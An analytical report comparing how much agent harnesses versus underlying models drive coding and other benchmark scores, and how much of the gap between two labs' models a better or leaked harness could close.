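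The model, the harness and the pairing of the two together explain 3.3 percent of the variance in single results. Roughly 80 percent of that explained variance comes from the model, 9 percent from the harness and 11 percent from the pairing, which is close to Bulut's result for the crossed SWE-bench runs. The harness's 0.3 percent share of the total variance doesn't prove that harnesses don't matter, because even the model explains only 2.7 percent.

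### A test in medicine

Developers have tuned their harnesses most for programming, so harnesses might differ more on other tasks. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, on 107 medical tasks. The agents had to calculate clinical scores, find facts in long patient histories, work through clinical data (for example, to find drug trials a patient could join), and operate the websites that hospitals and insurers use. The researchers ran each combination of model, harness and task three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts.

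Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58 percent of the variance, the harness for 12 percent, the particular pairing of the two for 12 percent and noise for 18 percent. Without the noise, the model accounts for 71 percent and the harness and the pairing for about 15 percent each. The harness effect is close to Bulut's for the crossed SWE-bench runs, but the pairing matters more than it did there. The shares also vary widely between kinds of task. The harness and the pairing together account for 40 percent of the variance on the patient histories. On the clinical data work, where the agents rarely succeeded, noise alone accounts for 40 percent.

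The recorded attempts show that scores on the calculation and patient-history tasks differed between harnesses mainly because agents delivered an answer more often in some harnesses than in others. For the same model, the proportion of attempts that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions a model answered in every harness, its scores varied by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. ZeroClaw, an open-source harness, reached the one-hour time limit, and so scored nothing, in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations with the model Qwen3.6-35B.

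Wang and colleagues also built a small harness in which they could switch off one component at a time. They limited how much text the model could take in, so that the harness would have to compress long conversations. With compression switched off, Qwen3.6's average score on the hospital websites fell from 0.44 to about 0.05, because the conversation outgrew the limit in 67 of 72 attempts. At the models' normal limits, however, compression was rarely needed, running in only 2 to 5 percent of attempts in the commercial and open-source harnesses. The effect of planning varied by model. Without a to-do list, GPT-OSS-120B's average on the websites fell from 0.18 to about zero, while Qwen3.6's did not clearly change.

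### Where the largest gaps come from

Some published gaps are so large that they seem to contradict this. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) used a shared evaluation harness to run agents on nine benchmarks in programming, science, web browsing and customer service. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results for a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 68 percent of the tasks in a harness called SWE-Agent and 34 percent in the leaderboard's own Generalist agent. GPT-5 resolved 46 and 12 percent, also a 34-point gap, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

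The 34-point gap amounts to 17 of the 50 tasks, too many to put down to chance. But SWE-Agent is a harness for repairing code, while the Generalist is an all-purpose agent that the leaderboard also uses for customer service and for reproducing scientific papers. The gap therefore measures how much worse a model does at a specialised job when it uses a general-purpose harness. A company that already sells a coding agent has almost certainly dealt with that problem.

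In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models in six harnesses on 106 tasks from office work, data analysis, programming and similar fields. NanoBot, a compact open-source harness, averaged 76.2, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness for personal assistants, averaged 52.4, a spread of 23.8 points. Each score is how much of the task the agent completed, multiplied by another language model's grade for how well the agent worked. The grading explains little of the gap, since the two harnesses are still 21.6 points apart on completion alone.

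*Claw-SWE-Bench*, which has 350 programming tasks, ranks the same two harnesses in the opposite order. OpenClaw beat NanoBot with all three models tested, by 2.5, 8.4 and 0.2 points. The tasks differ, and the versions and settings of the harnesses probably do too. Yao and colleagues started from each harness's default settings and enabled only the tools and permissions that their tasks required. The reversal shows that OpenClaw's lower score in their test didn't come from a permanent weakness of the software, so a developer can't use the 23.8-point gap to predict the gain from switching between them.

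*Claw-SWE-Bench* also reports the largest jump, from 19.3 to 71.2 percent for the model GLM 5.1. The harness was OpenClaw in both cases, but the adapter changed. The adapter is the code that connects OpenClaw to the evaluation harness. With the bare adapter, the model had to write its solution as a patch, a text file that lists every changed line in a strict format. A wrong line number or a missing line break is enough to make a patch unusable, and the evaluation harness could not apply 69.1 percent of the patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's own software produced the patch, which cut these failures to below 1.5 percent.

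About 31 percent of the bare adapter's patches were usable, and it solved 19.3 percent of all tasks, so roughly 62 percent of its usable patches solved their task. For the full adapter, that figure is about 72 percent. Most of the 52-point jump therefore came from fixing how answers were delivered. A competitor with a working product would have found and fixed that fault long before anyone's source code leaked.

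Grading errors can also look like harness effects. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the grader caused one gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, between the Generalist and a harness written for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench Airline. Bulut found two SWE-bench runs whose files wrongly marked most or all of the tasks as failures. Including those runs would have raised the estimated pairing variance more than fivefold. When a gap is 30 points or more, the first step is to check whether the software recorded the answers correctly.

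### How much competent harnesses differ

*Claw-SWE-Bench* provides the best evidence on how much working harnesses differ, because its main test runs seven of them with three models through the full adapter. The gap between the best and worst harness is 10.2 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent, a harness designed to use few tokens, comes last with every model. An automatically improved version of it comes second to last, even though it was improved using the test tasks.

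Applying the formula to the 21 average scores attributes 77 percent of the variance to the model, 18 percent to the harness and 5 percent to the pairing. Without GenericAgent and its improved version, the shares are 91, 6 and 3 percent, and the gaps between the best and worst harness shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. Excluding the weakest harnesses after seeing the scores slightly understates the harness's share, but the comparison shows that one design poorly suited to the job can account for much of that share.

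The weakest model's performance varied most with the harness here, as Inkling's did in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which compares four harnesses across five models, reports that Harness-Bench found the same pattern. A strong model can probably work around an awkward tool or an unhelpful error message more easily than a weak one can. If so, a good harness helps a competitor less as the competitor's model improves.

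Zhang and colleagues argue, by contrast, that the harness often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar strength. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, then ran each on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with minimal, improved and full versions of a harness. On average, changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model.

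Both findings can be true, because the harness's share of the differences in performance depends on which models are compared. The SWE-bench runs in Bulut's data span three years of progress, and their resolve rates range from 0.4 to 79.2 percent. A harness that adds 5 points accounts for little of that range, but among three models that differ by 5 points or less, it matters at least as much as the choice of model. The number of points a competitor would gain from the harness is therefore more informative than either share.

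Moving from the minimal to the full harness added 13.0 points for GLM-5.1 and 8.5 each for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. But the minimal harness is a weak starting point. It has no context compression, no retries after errors and no checks on the model's work, and it limits agents to 50 steps. Moving from the improved harness to the full one added 9.0 points for GLM-5.1, 5.0 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. With two runs of 100 tasks for each combination of model and harness, a difference of a few points could be luck.

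Zhang and colleagues say that their claim would be weakened if a test with comparable models showed that the model matters more than the harness. The experiment by Dan and colleagues is close to such a test, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 perform almost equally well. Switching the model changed the score by less than two points, and so did switching the harness. Mini-SWE-agent is also a minimal harness, but the models had a million-token context window and no limit on the number of steps, so compression mattered much less.

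*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that harnesses have a large effect. Its reanalysis of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found no sign that models varied more than harnesses. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the reliability of the leaderboard's benchmarks was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete agents, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. However, each benchmark used only two or three harnesses, often a specialised one and the Generalist. The results are therefore more informative about how much an unsuitable harness hurts performance than about the difference between two products such as Claude Code and Codex.

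A minimal harness that works well for repairing code can still fall well short on other tasks. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 33.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent and 49.6 percent in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

### The case for disclosing the harness

Because every score depends on both the model and the harness, Zhang and colleagues want developers to describe the harness whenever they publish a benchmark result. They propose a "harness card" that covers seven aspects of the set-up, including the tools, the compression rules, the retry rules and the checks on the model's output. To compare models, a benchmark would either use one fixed harness for all of them or test at least two models in at least two harnesses. A fixed harness costs less to run but may suit one model better than the others.

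Adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem, because if a harness favours one model, every additional task in that harness repeats the advantage. Hardy and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10. Bulut recommends running every new model in one reference harness, and a few strong models in every new harness, to separate the effects of the model and the harness.

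Knowing the name and settings of the harness is sometimes not enough to interpret a score, because the harness does the work that the benchmark is supposed to test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) describes a data-collection benchmark on which Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, and the grader mostly checked the format. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted data with the correct answers, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that used a harness that does this much would find that the choice of model has almost no effect, even when the models are very different.

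Disclosure also has a drawback for a lab that keeps its harness closed. Even without seeing any code, competitors would learn much of the design from a complete card, including which tools the agent has, how the model calls them and when the harness compresses a conversation.

### What a competitor with a competent harness would gain

A competitor that already has a working product would gain less from a better harness than the gap between the worst and best harnesses in a study suggests. If it switched from the middle one of the five stronger harnesses in *Claw-SWE-Bench* to Hermes, the best with all three models, it would gain 3.4 points with GLM 5.1, 4.5 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 2.1 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, even a switch from the worst harness to the best would add only 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3. Gains of this size can decide whose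 agent is ahead when two companies' models are a few points apart, but they can't make up for a model that is 15 or 20 points behind.

Neither study behind these estimates tested the leading closed harness, Claude Code, with the competitors' models. Wang and colleagues did, although with fairly small models and on medical tasks. In 20 comparisons, each using one model on one kind of task, the best harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up only twice. Both times it was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B. On the hospital websites, that model averaged 0.26 in Claude Code and no more than 0.03 in any of the other four harnesses. A leading harness can therefore greatly improve a particular model's performance, but in most of the comparisons it had no clear advantage.

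A developer can tell which case applies by running its own model in Claude Code and several open harnesses. If the model does much better in another harness, as Inkling did in OpenCode, the developer's own harness has a weakness worth looking for. Source code would make the weakness easier to find, but the leading lab's code would help only with what the open harnesses lack.

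## Does a harness built for one lab's models work with another's?

Most models work in another lab's harness, often about as well as in their own lab's, but some can do much worse. One small model from Alibaba resolved nine times as many tasks in Alibaba's harness as in OpenAI's. Some features of a leading harness help any model and others help only the model its developer had in mind, so how much a competitor gains from copying the harness depends on the mix.

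### Why a borrowed harness can fit badly

A model learns during training how to call tools, and harnesses differ in the calls they accept. To change a line in a file, one harness may require the old and new text in separate fields, while another requires a patch or a shell command. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model trained in several harnesses, also describes models that come to depend on a harness's control loop. If the training harness always prompted the model to review its work and controlled when it stopped, the model may plan badly in a harness that does neither.

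Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, ran Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-4B on SWE-bench Verified in four harnesses. It resolved 34.6 percent of the tasks in Alibaba's Qwen Code, 34.2 percent in Pi and 29.8 percent in Claude Code, but only 3.8 percent in Codex. They attribute the low score to Codex's unfamiliar action format and to how it handles context and submits patches. Training the model inside Codex raised its score to 26.4 percent. The same training in the other three harnesses added only 0.6 to 6.2 points, so most of the gain in Codex probably came from learning its conventions. A larger Qwen model had similar trouble on a different benchmark, scoring 32.5 percent in ZeroClaw but 12.2 percent in Codex and 11.4 percent in OpenClaw, according to *OpenForgeRL* (2026).

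Even a large, recent model can repeatedly misuse a single tool. In the tests for *Finding the Right Fit*, OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating the same failing action, and only one of those runs scored above zero. In 48 of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was calling the file editor without supplying the content of the edit. Kimi K3 did not make this error in openJiuwen, an open-source agent framework that has separate tools for writing and editing files.

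Time limits on commands can matter as much as tool formats. Pi has no default limit, which suits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because that model sets its own on more than half of its shell commands. In one task, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP with a script that lacked the command to quit. In Pi, GIMP hung until the 40-minute deadline and the run failed. openJiuwen cut the command off after five minutes and returned an error. Kimi K3 then found the cause, and the whole run took 11 minutes. A lab whose model sets its own time limits has little reason to add a default, so a competitor that copied its harness might not notice the omission until its own model's commands began to hang.

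Developing a model and a harness together can make the model worse in other harnesses. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that supervised training on recorded solutions lowered the share of SWE-bench Lite tasks that one model resolved in the mini-SWE-agent harness from 34.7 to 24.7 percent. In the harness its developers had improved alongside it, the trained model resolved 35.0 percent. It failed to submit a patch on 64 tasks there, compared with 155 in mini-SWE-agent.

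### Labs' own harnesses against the alternatives

If a close fit between model and harness mattered a lot, each lab's model should do best in that lab's own harness. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *Harness or Model?* by running Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, GPT-5.5 in Codex, and both models in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with many providers. Each combination attempted 80 private tasks twice. Sixty-one tasks came from three private codebases at Arjmandi's own organisation, and the other 19 were programming-contest problems newer than the models' training data.

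Neither lab's own harness clearly outperformed deepagents on average. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8 percent of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0 percent in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6 percent in Codex and 54.4 percent in deepagents. The 95 percent intervals for the native harness's advantage are −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so a difference of several points in either direction remains possible. The two labs' own agents had disagreed in a trial run on nearly a third of the tasks tested, compared with a tenth of the full collection, so the averages may not hold for ordinary work.

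The average for Opus combines two opposite results. The native harness scored 9.0 points lower than the other harness on the repository tasks (37.7 against 46.7 percent) but 23.7 points higher on the contest problems (84.2 against 60.5 percent). Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs a new test. GPT-5.5, by contrast, solved every contest problem in both harnesses and did about equally well in both on the repository tasks.

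*Finding the Right Fit* compares native harnesses with four others: OpenHands, Pi, openJiuwen and DeepSeek Harness. Its three benchmarks cover general terminal use (TUA-Bench), professional work (ALE-CLI) and hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4). The table gives scores out of 100, with the average of the four alternatives in the last column.

| Model and benchmark | Native harness | Best alternative | Average alternative |
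|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 65.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 53.1 | 49.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 57.1 | 40.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 60.3 | 54.0 |

GPT-6 Astra never scored highest with Codex, its native harness, while Claude scored highest with Claude Code on two of three benchmarks. But beating all four alternative harnesses is hard, partly because the highest of several scores tends to be inflated by luck. Claude scored 5 to 8 points higher with Claude Code than its average with the alternatives, while GPT-6 Astra's scores with Codex were within 2 points of its average. Claude may therefore benefit from its native harness in a way that GPT-6 Astra does not, although each combination of model and harness attempted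 each task only once.

DeepSeek's harness did little for DeepSeek's own model. Of the four harnesses tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored lowest with DeepSeek's on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI. It scored highest with DeepSeek's on Terminal-Bench 4, but solved only 6 of 63 tasks. The researchers used an early version of the harness, which DeepSeek may since have improved.

### When the ranking of models changes

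The ranking of the two leading models on Terminal-Bench 4 depended on the harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 7.9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra with OpenHands and 30.2 points lower with Pi.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that results varied much less between harnesses on 36 long research tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips. They ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code in Claude Code, in the models' native harnesses and in OpenCode. Agents had 2 to 12 hours per task, and each combination of model and harness had three attempts. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's best-of-three score differed by more than 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

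The average of the three attempts varied somewhat more. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.019 higher in Codex than in Claude Code, and Kimi averaged 0.055 higher in Moonshot's Kimi Code. In OpenCode, which neither lab built, they averaged 0.014 and 0.046 higher than in Claude Code. Switching from Claude Code to OpenCode therefore produced most of the improvement that each lab's own harness did. Opus had only one alternative harness, because Claude Code is its native one.

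Several differences between the studies could explain why only one of them found a reversal. An agent with hours to work can recover from a rejected command, and a best-of-three score hides occasional failures caused by the harness. Terminal-Bench 4, by contrast, gives no partial credit, and each combination of model and harness had one attempt per task. The size of the gap between the models matters too. Even on Terminal-Bench 4, changing the harness did not reverse GPT-6 Astra's lead over Kimi K3, which was at least 25 points in all four harnesses.

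### Other labs' models inside Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code was competitive with other harnesses when running Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. The model resolved 62.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, compared with 64.0 percent in OpenHands and 57.2 percent in OpenCode, according to *LEGO-RL* (2026). *DCAS* (2026), a study of planning in coding agents, nevertheless describes Claude Code as "tightly coupled to Anthropic models".

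In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models on deontic reasoning, which means applying written rules to the facts of a case. In one task, the agent had to search a file containing the law to calculate a person's US tax. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the model received the whole law in a single prompt and had no tools.

| Model | Claude Code | Best other harness | No harness |
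|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.3 | 14.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37.1 | 22.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28.6 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.4 | 77.1 | 52.8 |

Claude Code was the best harness for three of the four models, but it clearly beat the plain prompt only for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Qwen3.5-397B did far better in Terminus-KIRA, a harness designed to stop strong models from submitting unfinished work. The same harness cut Qwen3.5-35B's score to 11.4 percent. Here the fit seems to have depended more on the model's strength than on which lab trained it. Speed also mattered, because the open-weight models ran out of time in a quarter of their Terminus-KIRA attempts.

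A harness can also be a poor fit for the task, whichever model it runs. On the tax problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 34.3 percent in OpenAI's own Codex and 60.0 percent in Terminus-KIRA. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested four models on 41 electrical engineering problems in OpenCode and in Aider, a harness for editing code. The problems called for written answers, and all four models scored lower in Aider, by 0.08 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only GLM-4.6 had been tested, its 0.34-point drop could have been mistaken for a poor fit between that model and Aider.

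Everyday use can feel smoother than these results suggest. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes one user's experience of redirecting Claude Code's requests to Kimi K3. The user found it slow at first but forgot about the change within an hour, though they still preferred Claude Opus for difficult work. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and a user could easily miss a loss of a few percentage points. Moonshot itself lists sensitivity to the surrounding software among Kimi K3's limitations.

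Anthropic's models may get more from Claude Code than other models do. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on security tasks in two harnesses with the same prompts, tools and limits. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts in Claude Code and 20 of 70 in OpenCode. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in thirty. The whole lead came from one of two groups of tasks, and OpenCode was ahead by one success in the other. The researchers had switched off both harnesses' built-in tools, so Claude Code's file and search tools can't explain the lead, but its prompts, control loop or handling of context might.

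Because the test used an Anthropic model, the result could reflect a better harness or a closer fit with Claude. Results for other labs' models are mixed. Qwen3.5-35B also scored 5.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code than in OpenCode, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly better in OpenCode on the long research tasks.

### Moving a tuned harness to another model

Some researchers now use software to tune harnesses automatically. The software runs an agent, examines the failures, changes the harness and tries again. Researchers can then run a different model in the finished harness to see how many of the improvements depend on the original model.

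In two studies, the gains from tuning a harness for one model transferred well to others. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports that a harness tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex raised that model's score on Terminal-Bench by 8.4 points. Six other models all improved in the same harness, by 10 points on average. In *Harness^2* (2026), a harness tuned for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash raised GLM-5's score on programming tasks from 58.5 to 75.8. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, gained only 2.6 points on programming and 1.1 on office work.

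Other studies found weaker transfer between models. *VERSE* (2026) tested ten tuned harnesses for code repair with a new model, and the average gain was close to zero. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness tuned for the model Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on security tasks by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, but a harness tuned for Gemma raised it by 32.2.

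*VERSE* offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results: fixes for errors that many models make, such as misplaced quotation marks in shell commands, help other models too, but fixes for one model's peculiar habits do not. This would also explain why GLM-5 gained so much in both successful studies while Opus 4.8 gained little, since a model that already handles its tools well has fewer common errors left to fix.

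Gains can also depend on the kind of task. Li and colleagues tuned Claude Code's instructions and hooks for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, using three tasks in which the agent had to make software run faster. LongCat-2.0's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 on tasks of that kind. The tuned harness brought no clear improvement on unrelated tasks.

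### How much of the value travels with the code

*Finding the Right Fit* tested all five of its models in the same four harnesses, so we can apply the formula from the previous section to its scores and roughly estimate how much a harness affects all models and how much it affects particular ones. The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent. With only one attempt per task, the calculation can't separate the effect of pairing a particular model with a particular harness from chance.

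| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Pairing and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33 | 30 | 37 |
| ALE-CLI | 33 | 36 | 31 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88 | 2 | 10 |

The harness column measures how much a harness helps the average model, so it represents the value that carries over to other labs' models. On TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, the harness's share is about half of the variance that does not come from the model alone. On Terminal-Bench 4, it is only about 15 percent, mainly because Claude and GPT-6 Astra did best in different harnesses. These figures are somewhat too low because chance inflates the last column. In two of the code-repair comparisons in the previous section, where the pairing accounted for only 5 percent of the variance, the harness's share was about three-quarters.

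A good harness for code repair would therefore probably keep most of its value with a new model, but a harness for other kinds of work would keep less. None of these three estimates includes Claude Code running several labs' models, so they are only a rough guide to what its source code would be worth.

A competitor with the source code can also change the parts that don't suit its model, for example by splitting one editing tool into two for Kimi K3. But it could tune its own harness the same way. *Reinforcement Building* tuned a harness to a model with only a few hundred practice attempts, and every model tested gained most from the harness built for that model.

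## How much of the gap between two models can a better harness close?

The leader's harness can close most of the gap between two models or none of it, depending largely on the harness the weaker model used before. The share closed can also vary widely for the same two models. In one experiment from September 2026, better handling of long conversations closed 70 percent of the gap between a medium and a large model when the context window was short, but only 15 percent when it was four times as long.

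### Calculating the share

Let *S*(model, harness) be the score of a model in a harness. The leader is the developer with the higher score, and the follower is the competitor that gets the leader's code. The share of the gap that closes is then:

share closed = [*S*(follower, leader's harness) − *S*(follower, its own best harness)] ÷ [*S*(leader, leader's harness) − *S*(follower, its own best harness)]

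The share is the number of points the follower gains by switching to the leader's harness, divided by the gap before the switch. In the example from the first section, the follower gained 3 points of a 10-point gap, so the share is 30 percent. A share of 100 percent means the follower has caught up. A negative share means the follower's model does worse in the leader's harness than in its own, in which case the follower can keep its own harness and gain nothing.

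What stays open after the switch is *S*(leader, leader's harness) − *S*(follower, leader's harness), the difference between the two models in the same software.

The baseline should be the follower's own best harness, and this is the easiest part of the comparison to get wrong. Researchers often use a minimal harness instead, which overstates what a company with a working product would gain from a better one.

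### A worked example from 2025

Some older scores on SWE-bench Verified show how much the baseline matters. Both models are Anthropic's, so the older one stands in for a follower's model, and the open-source OpenHands stands in for the leader's harness. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands at 77.6 percent, from a run submitted in November 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.8 percent in mini-SWE-agent, and Hu and colleagues put its gain from OpenHands at 13.6 points. On these figures, OpenHands narrows the gap by 55 percent, from 24.8 points to 11.2.

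However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made five attempts at each task to reach 66.4 percent in OpenHands, according to the OpenHands team's own account, *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025). The team discarded the solutions that failed certain tests, and a critic, a separate model trained to judge solutions, picked one of the rest. With one attempt, the score was 60.6 percent, so the harness alone closed 7.8 points, or 31 percent of the gap. The other 5.8 points came from extra computing power and the critic, whose weights a developer could withhold while publishing its harness.

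The table repeats the calculation for different starting points. "Tools" is another set-up on the leaderboard, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.2 percent. The gap is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| Follower's harness before the switch | Score before | Score in OpenHands | Gap before | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent (then five attempts and a critic) | 52.8 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 55 |
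| mini-SWE-agent (then one attempt) | 52.8 | 60.6 | 24.8 | 31 |
| OpenHands (one attempt) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 17.0 | 0 |
| "Tools" (then one attempt in OpenHands) | 63.2 | 60.6 | 14.4 | −18 |

A follower that already had OpenHands gains nothing from its release, and one that had the "Tools" set-up would have had no reason to switch.

Even the 31 percent is a rough figure. OpenHands changed in the seven months between the two runs. The leaderboard also mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and review them, according to SWE-bench, so the scores may not reflect equal computing power. Scores also vary by chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran one model in one harness ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The results spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points, with standard deviations above 1.5. If each of the three scores in the calculation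 has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the share could be anywhere from about 17 to 46 percent.

OpenHands seems to have done much less for the stronger model. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, gives Opus 4.5 a score of 76.4 percent in mini-SWE-agent, only 1.2 points below its score in OpenHands. The harness had contributed almost nothing to the leader's advantage, yet it could close nearly a third of the gap for a follower with nothing better. (SWE-bench warns that results from different major versions of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable, so the 1.2 points are approximate too.)

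Newer models soon did better without the elaborate harness. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 70.0 percent of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had resolved with OpenHands, five attempts and a critic. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97.0 percent in the same harness and DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4 percent, a difference of three tasks out of 500. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

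### Compensating for weak models or amplifying strong ones

Releasing a harness narrows the gap if the harness mainly makes up for what a weak model does badly, but it helps the leader more than the follower if only a strong model can use its features. Hu and colleagues found both patterns, on different kinds of work.

The study ranked five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models from weakest to strongest within each family, and ran them all in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Each of the 20 combinations of model and harness attempted three benchmarks: a random sample of 300 repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, 70 tasks from ProgramBench, and the 54 tasks in GitTaskBench. In ProgramBench, the agent has to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one. In GitTaskBench, it has to work out for itself how to do a practical job with the code in an existing repository.

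On repairs, OpenCode helped the weaker Qwen models most. It solved 18 more tasks than mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3-Max (about 6 points), but only 8 more with Qwen3.7-Max (2.67 points). The pattern was less regular for the DeepSeek models. The old DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, the mid-range V3 and V3.1 gained more, and V4-Pro scored 34.3 percent in OpenCode and 33.7 percent in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of two tasks. Hu and colleagues suspect that a model has to be good enough to operate a complicated harness before it can benefit from one, but that a very good model can do most repairs without it.

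Their other evidence for this trend is weaker. They point out that the gain from OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.47 with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the 13.6-point gain includes five attempts and a critic. With a single attempt the gain is 7.8 points, so most of the decline disappears unless the newer run also used several attempts. The stronger model also had fewer failures left to fix. OpenHands fixed a net 17 percent of the tasks the older model failed in mini-SWE-agent, and 16 percent of those the newer model failed. Limited room to improve is less of a problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model that resolves a third of the tasks can still gain a lot.

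Vals AI's leaderboard suggests that an elaborate harness may no longer help the strongest models fix code. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified in the simpler mini-SWE-agent and 85.8 percent in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 resolved 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4 percent in Codex. A competitor with equally strong models could have scored lower on this benchmark by copying Claude Code or Codex than by using mini-SWE-agent.

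The pattern reversed on open-ended work. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode's advantage began with Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1, and weaker models in each family could not use its extra features. Hu and colleagues attribute the contrast to the tasks. A repair usually follows a familiar routine and touches a few functions, and developers have probably trained their models on many such tasks. Rebuilding a program can take tens of thousands of lines of code, and the model has to decide what to investigate, what to write first and when to test.

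A release would therefore help different competitors depending on the type of work. A developer with a weak model would gain most on routine repairs, where the leading models have the least left to gain. On large open-ended projects, the code would most help the leader's closest rivals. However, Hu and colleagues ran every model with extended reasoning switched off. A model that can think at length before it acts may cross the threshold sooner or need less help from the harness.

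### What five simple components were worth

Hu and colleagues tested the components of NanoHarness, their extended version of mini-SWE-agent, one at a time to find out which ones produce the gain. They ran the tests on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, using the strongest model from each family.

Specialised subagents helped most, adding 5.91 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4.46 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One subagent studied how the original program behaved, another compared the copy with the original, and a third reviewed the result before submission. The four file tools added 4.57 and 3.54 points, respectively. A to-do list helped a little, and written skills helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max.

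Two components lowered both models' scores. One was general-purpose subagents, with roles such as architecture design and code generation. The other was context compression, which lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.86 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 3.85. Hu and colleagues think compression removed details of the requirements that the agent needed later. The agents also seem to have rarely needed compression. Without it, the prompt averaged roughly 38,000 tokens per step for Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far below the 350,000 tokens allowed.

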